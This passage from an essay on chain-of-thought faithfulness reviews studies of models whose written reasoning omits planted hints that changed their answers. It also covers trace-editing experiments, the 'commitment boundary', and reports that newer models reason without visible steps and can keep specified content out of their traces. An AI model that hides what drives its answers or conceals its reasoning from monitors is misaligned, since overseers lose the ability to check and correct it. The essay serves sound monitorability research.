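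Which text the judge reads also matters. In a cruder keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answers shown to users mentioned it in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Another weakness is that Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Some answers may have switched to the hinted option for unrelated reasons, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention the hint leaves nothing out. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens.

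When a trace doesn't acknowledge a hint that influenced the answer, it omits a cause of that answer, but the written steps may still have had an effect. The hint could have led the model to write an argument that then led it to the answer. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so unless the answer key is mistaken, any argument for a hinted answer must contain a false premise or a step that goes from true claims to a false one. A step grader could therefore find the error without knowing about the hint.

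A hint to the right answer would be harder to detect because the trace could be flawless. Models may also be less likely to mention such hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If a model consistently answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, those arguments probably don't determine its answers. This happened for 13% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 7% with Claude Haiku 3.5 and only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low figure is compatible with its 25% in the hint experiment,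 because these questions contain no strong hint for it to leave out of its reasoning. A model could also pass this test by choosing consistent answers first and arguing for them afterwards.

### Changing the steps

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps led to it. Hint experiments address the first question. For the second, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Bogdan and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between steps, so that some steps could no longer draw on others, and found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the answer.

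An answer can stay the same after a step is deleted even if the model relied on that step. Suppose a trace calculates 13⁵ + 16⁵ and 17⁵ in full to show that they differ, then shows it again by comparing last digits. Deleting either argument leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model relied on both. A changed answer can mislead too, because corrupted text may simply disrupt the model's output. The best evidence is an answer that changes in the way the edit predicts. If a trace adds 48 and 24, and replacing 24 with 34 moves the answer from 72 to 82, the model evidently used that number.

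### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided corrupted text in their main experiment by cutting the trace at different points:

1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. After each sentence, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Record the answer and p_i, the model's confidence in it after sentence i.
4. Find the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}.

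They call that sentence the *commitment boundary*. If the confidence after each of five sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.96, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which raises it by 0.65.

Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic and science problems. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tended to settle on its answer in one sentence rather than gradually. Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models then kept hedging and rechecking, but their confidence in the answer stayed high. They call this later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

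They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems, shifting each by between 1 and 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later numbers, the model could still read the intact early part, but when they altered the early numbers, they removed the later part. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model may depend even on a successful check that leaves the answer unchanged, if a failed check would have made it reconsider.

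The experiment covers only traces that made a large difference to the model's confidence, on problems it couldn't answer correctly without one. So it can't show how often traces are unnecessary from the start. Scalena and colleagues also point out that forcing an answer may make the model commit to a guess it would otherwise have kept questioning.

They trained a small classifier to detect the boundary from the model's internal activations, and used its signals to decide when to stop the reasoning. On competition mathematics, stopping at the first signal cut 39% of the trace and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut 26% and kept 98%. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from stopping before the real boundary.

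Steps that a model didn't need to reach its answer can still be useful to a reader. Suppose a model guesses an answer from a pattern in small cases and then writes a complete proof. The model's answer rests on the pattern, but a reader who follows the proof has excellent grounds for believing the result. Grading the proof is therefore enough to judge whether the answer is right. A reader who also wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs to know about the pattern, because it may not hold there.

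### Training on traces that make no sense

Written steps can also help a model without meaning what they appear to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to solve mazes, using traces of how a standard search algorithm found each solution. Another model, trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes, solved about as many and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Puduppully and colleagues' model, which learned from traces with scrambled sentences, also lost no accuracy on the hardest problems.

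The extra text may have let these models do more computation, or they may have learned to ignore it. Either way, improved accuracy after training on traces doesn't show that a model follows the reasoning in them. But these were small models trained on narrow tasks. A large model has learned from a vast amount of meaningful text, so it may use its steps differently.

### Answers without visible reasoning

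Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

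*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links the ability to reason without a written trace to *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at it, and some changes to a model's architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* transformer. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything.

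An answer without working is a leap in the written text, but whether the model itself leapt depends on what happened inside it. It may have remembered the answer, recognised a familiar type of problem, or worked through small steps in its activations. Schechter could stipulate that the aliens did no hidden arithmetic, but we have to find out whether a model did any.

The 40-minute figure doesn't settle this, because it measures difficulty for people. A student may spend most of that time looking for an approach that the model identifies at once. A question with known intermediate results, such as the last digit of 13⁵ + 16⁵, could provide more direct evidence. Small steps would produce the last digit of 13⁵, which is 3, then that of 16⁵, which is 6, and then their sum, 9.

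- Researchers could look for the 3 and the 6 in the model's activations and then change the 6 to a 5. If the answer became 8, the model was using that intermediate result. Finding the 6 without this effect would show only that the information was present.
- They could change the numbers in the question. A remembered answer wouldn't carry over to new numbers, but a method should.
- They could lengthen the calculation while keeping every step easy. Hidden steps should become less reliable as more of them have to happen in sequence, and extra passes through the layers should help. Neither should matter much for a remembered answer.
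- They could examine the mistakes. If the model works in steps, many of its wrong answers should be what it would get by making one slip and doing the rest correctly.

If a step is missing from a trace, that is only weak evidence that the model skipped it. In the institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

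If these experiments revealed small steps, and those steps followed a built-in rule, the model's answer wouldn't be a leap on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. Boghossian would probably want more, because he compares automatic thinking to having a conclusion come to mind, and holds that a fully rational thinker would lay out the reasoning behind such a conclusion before endorsing it.
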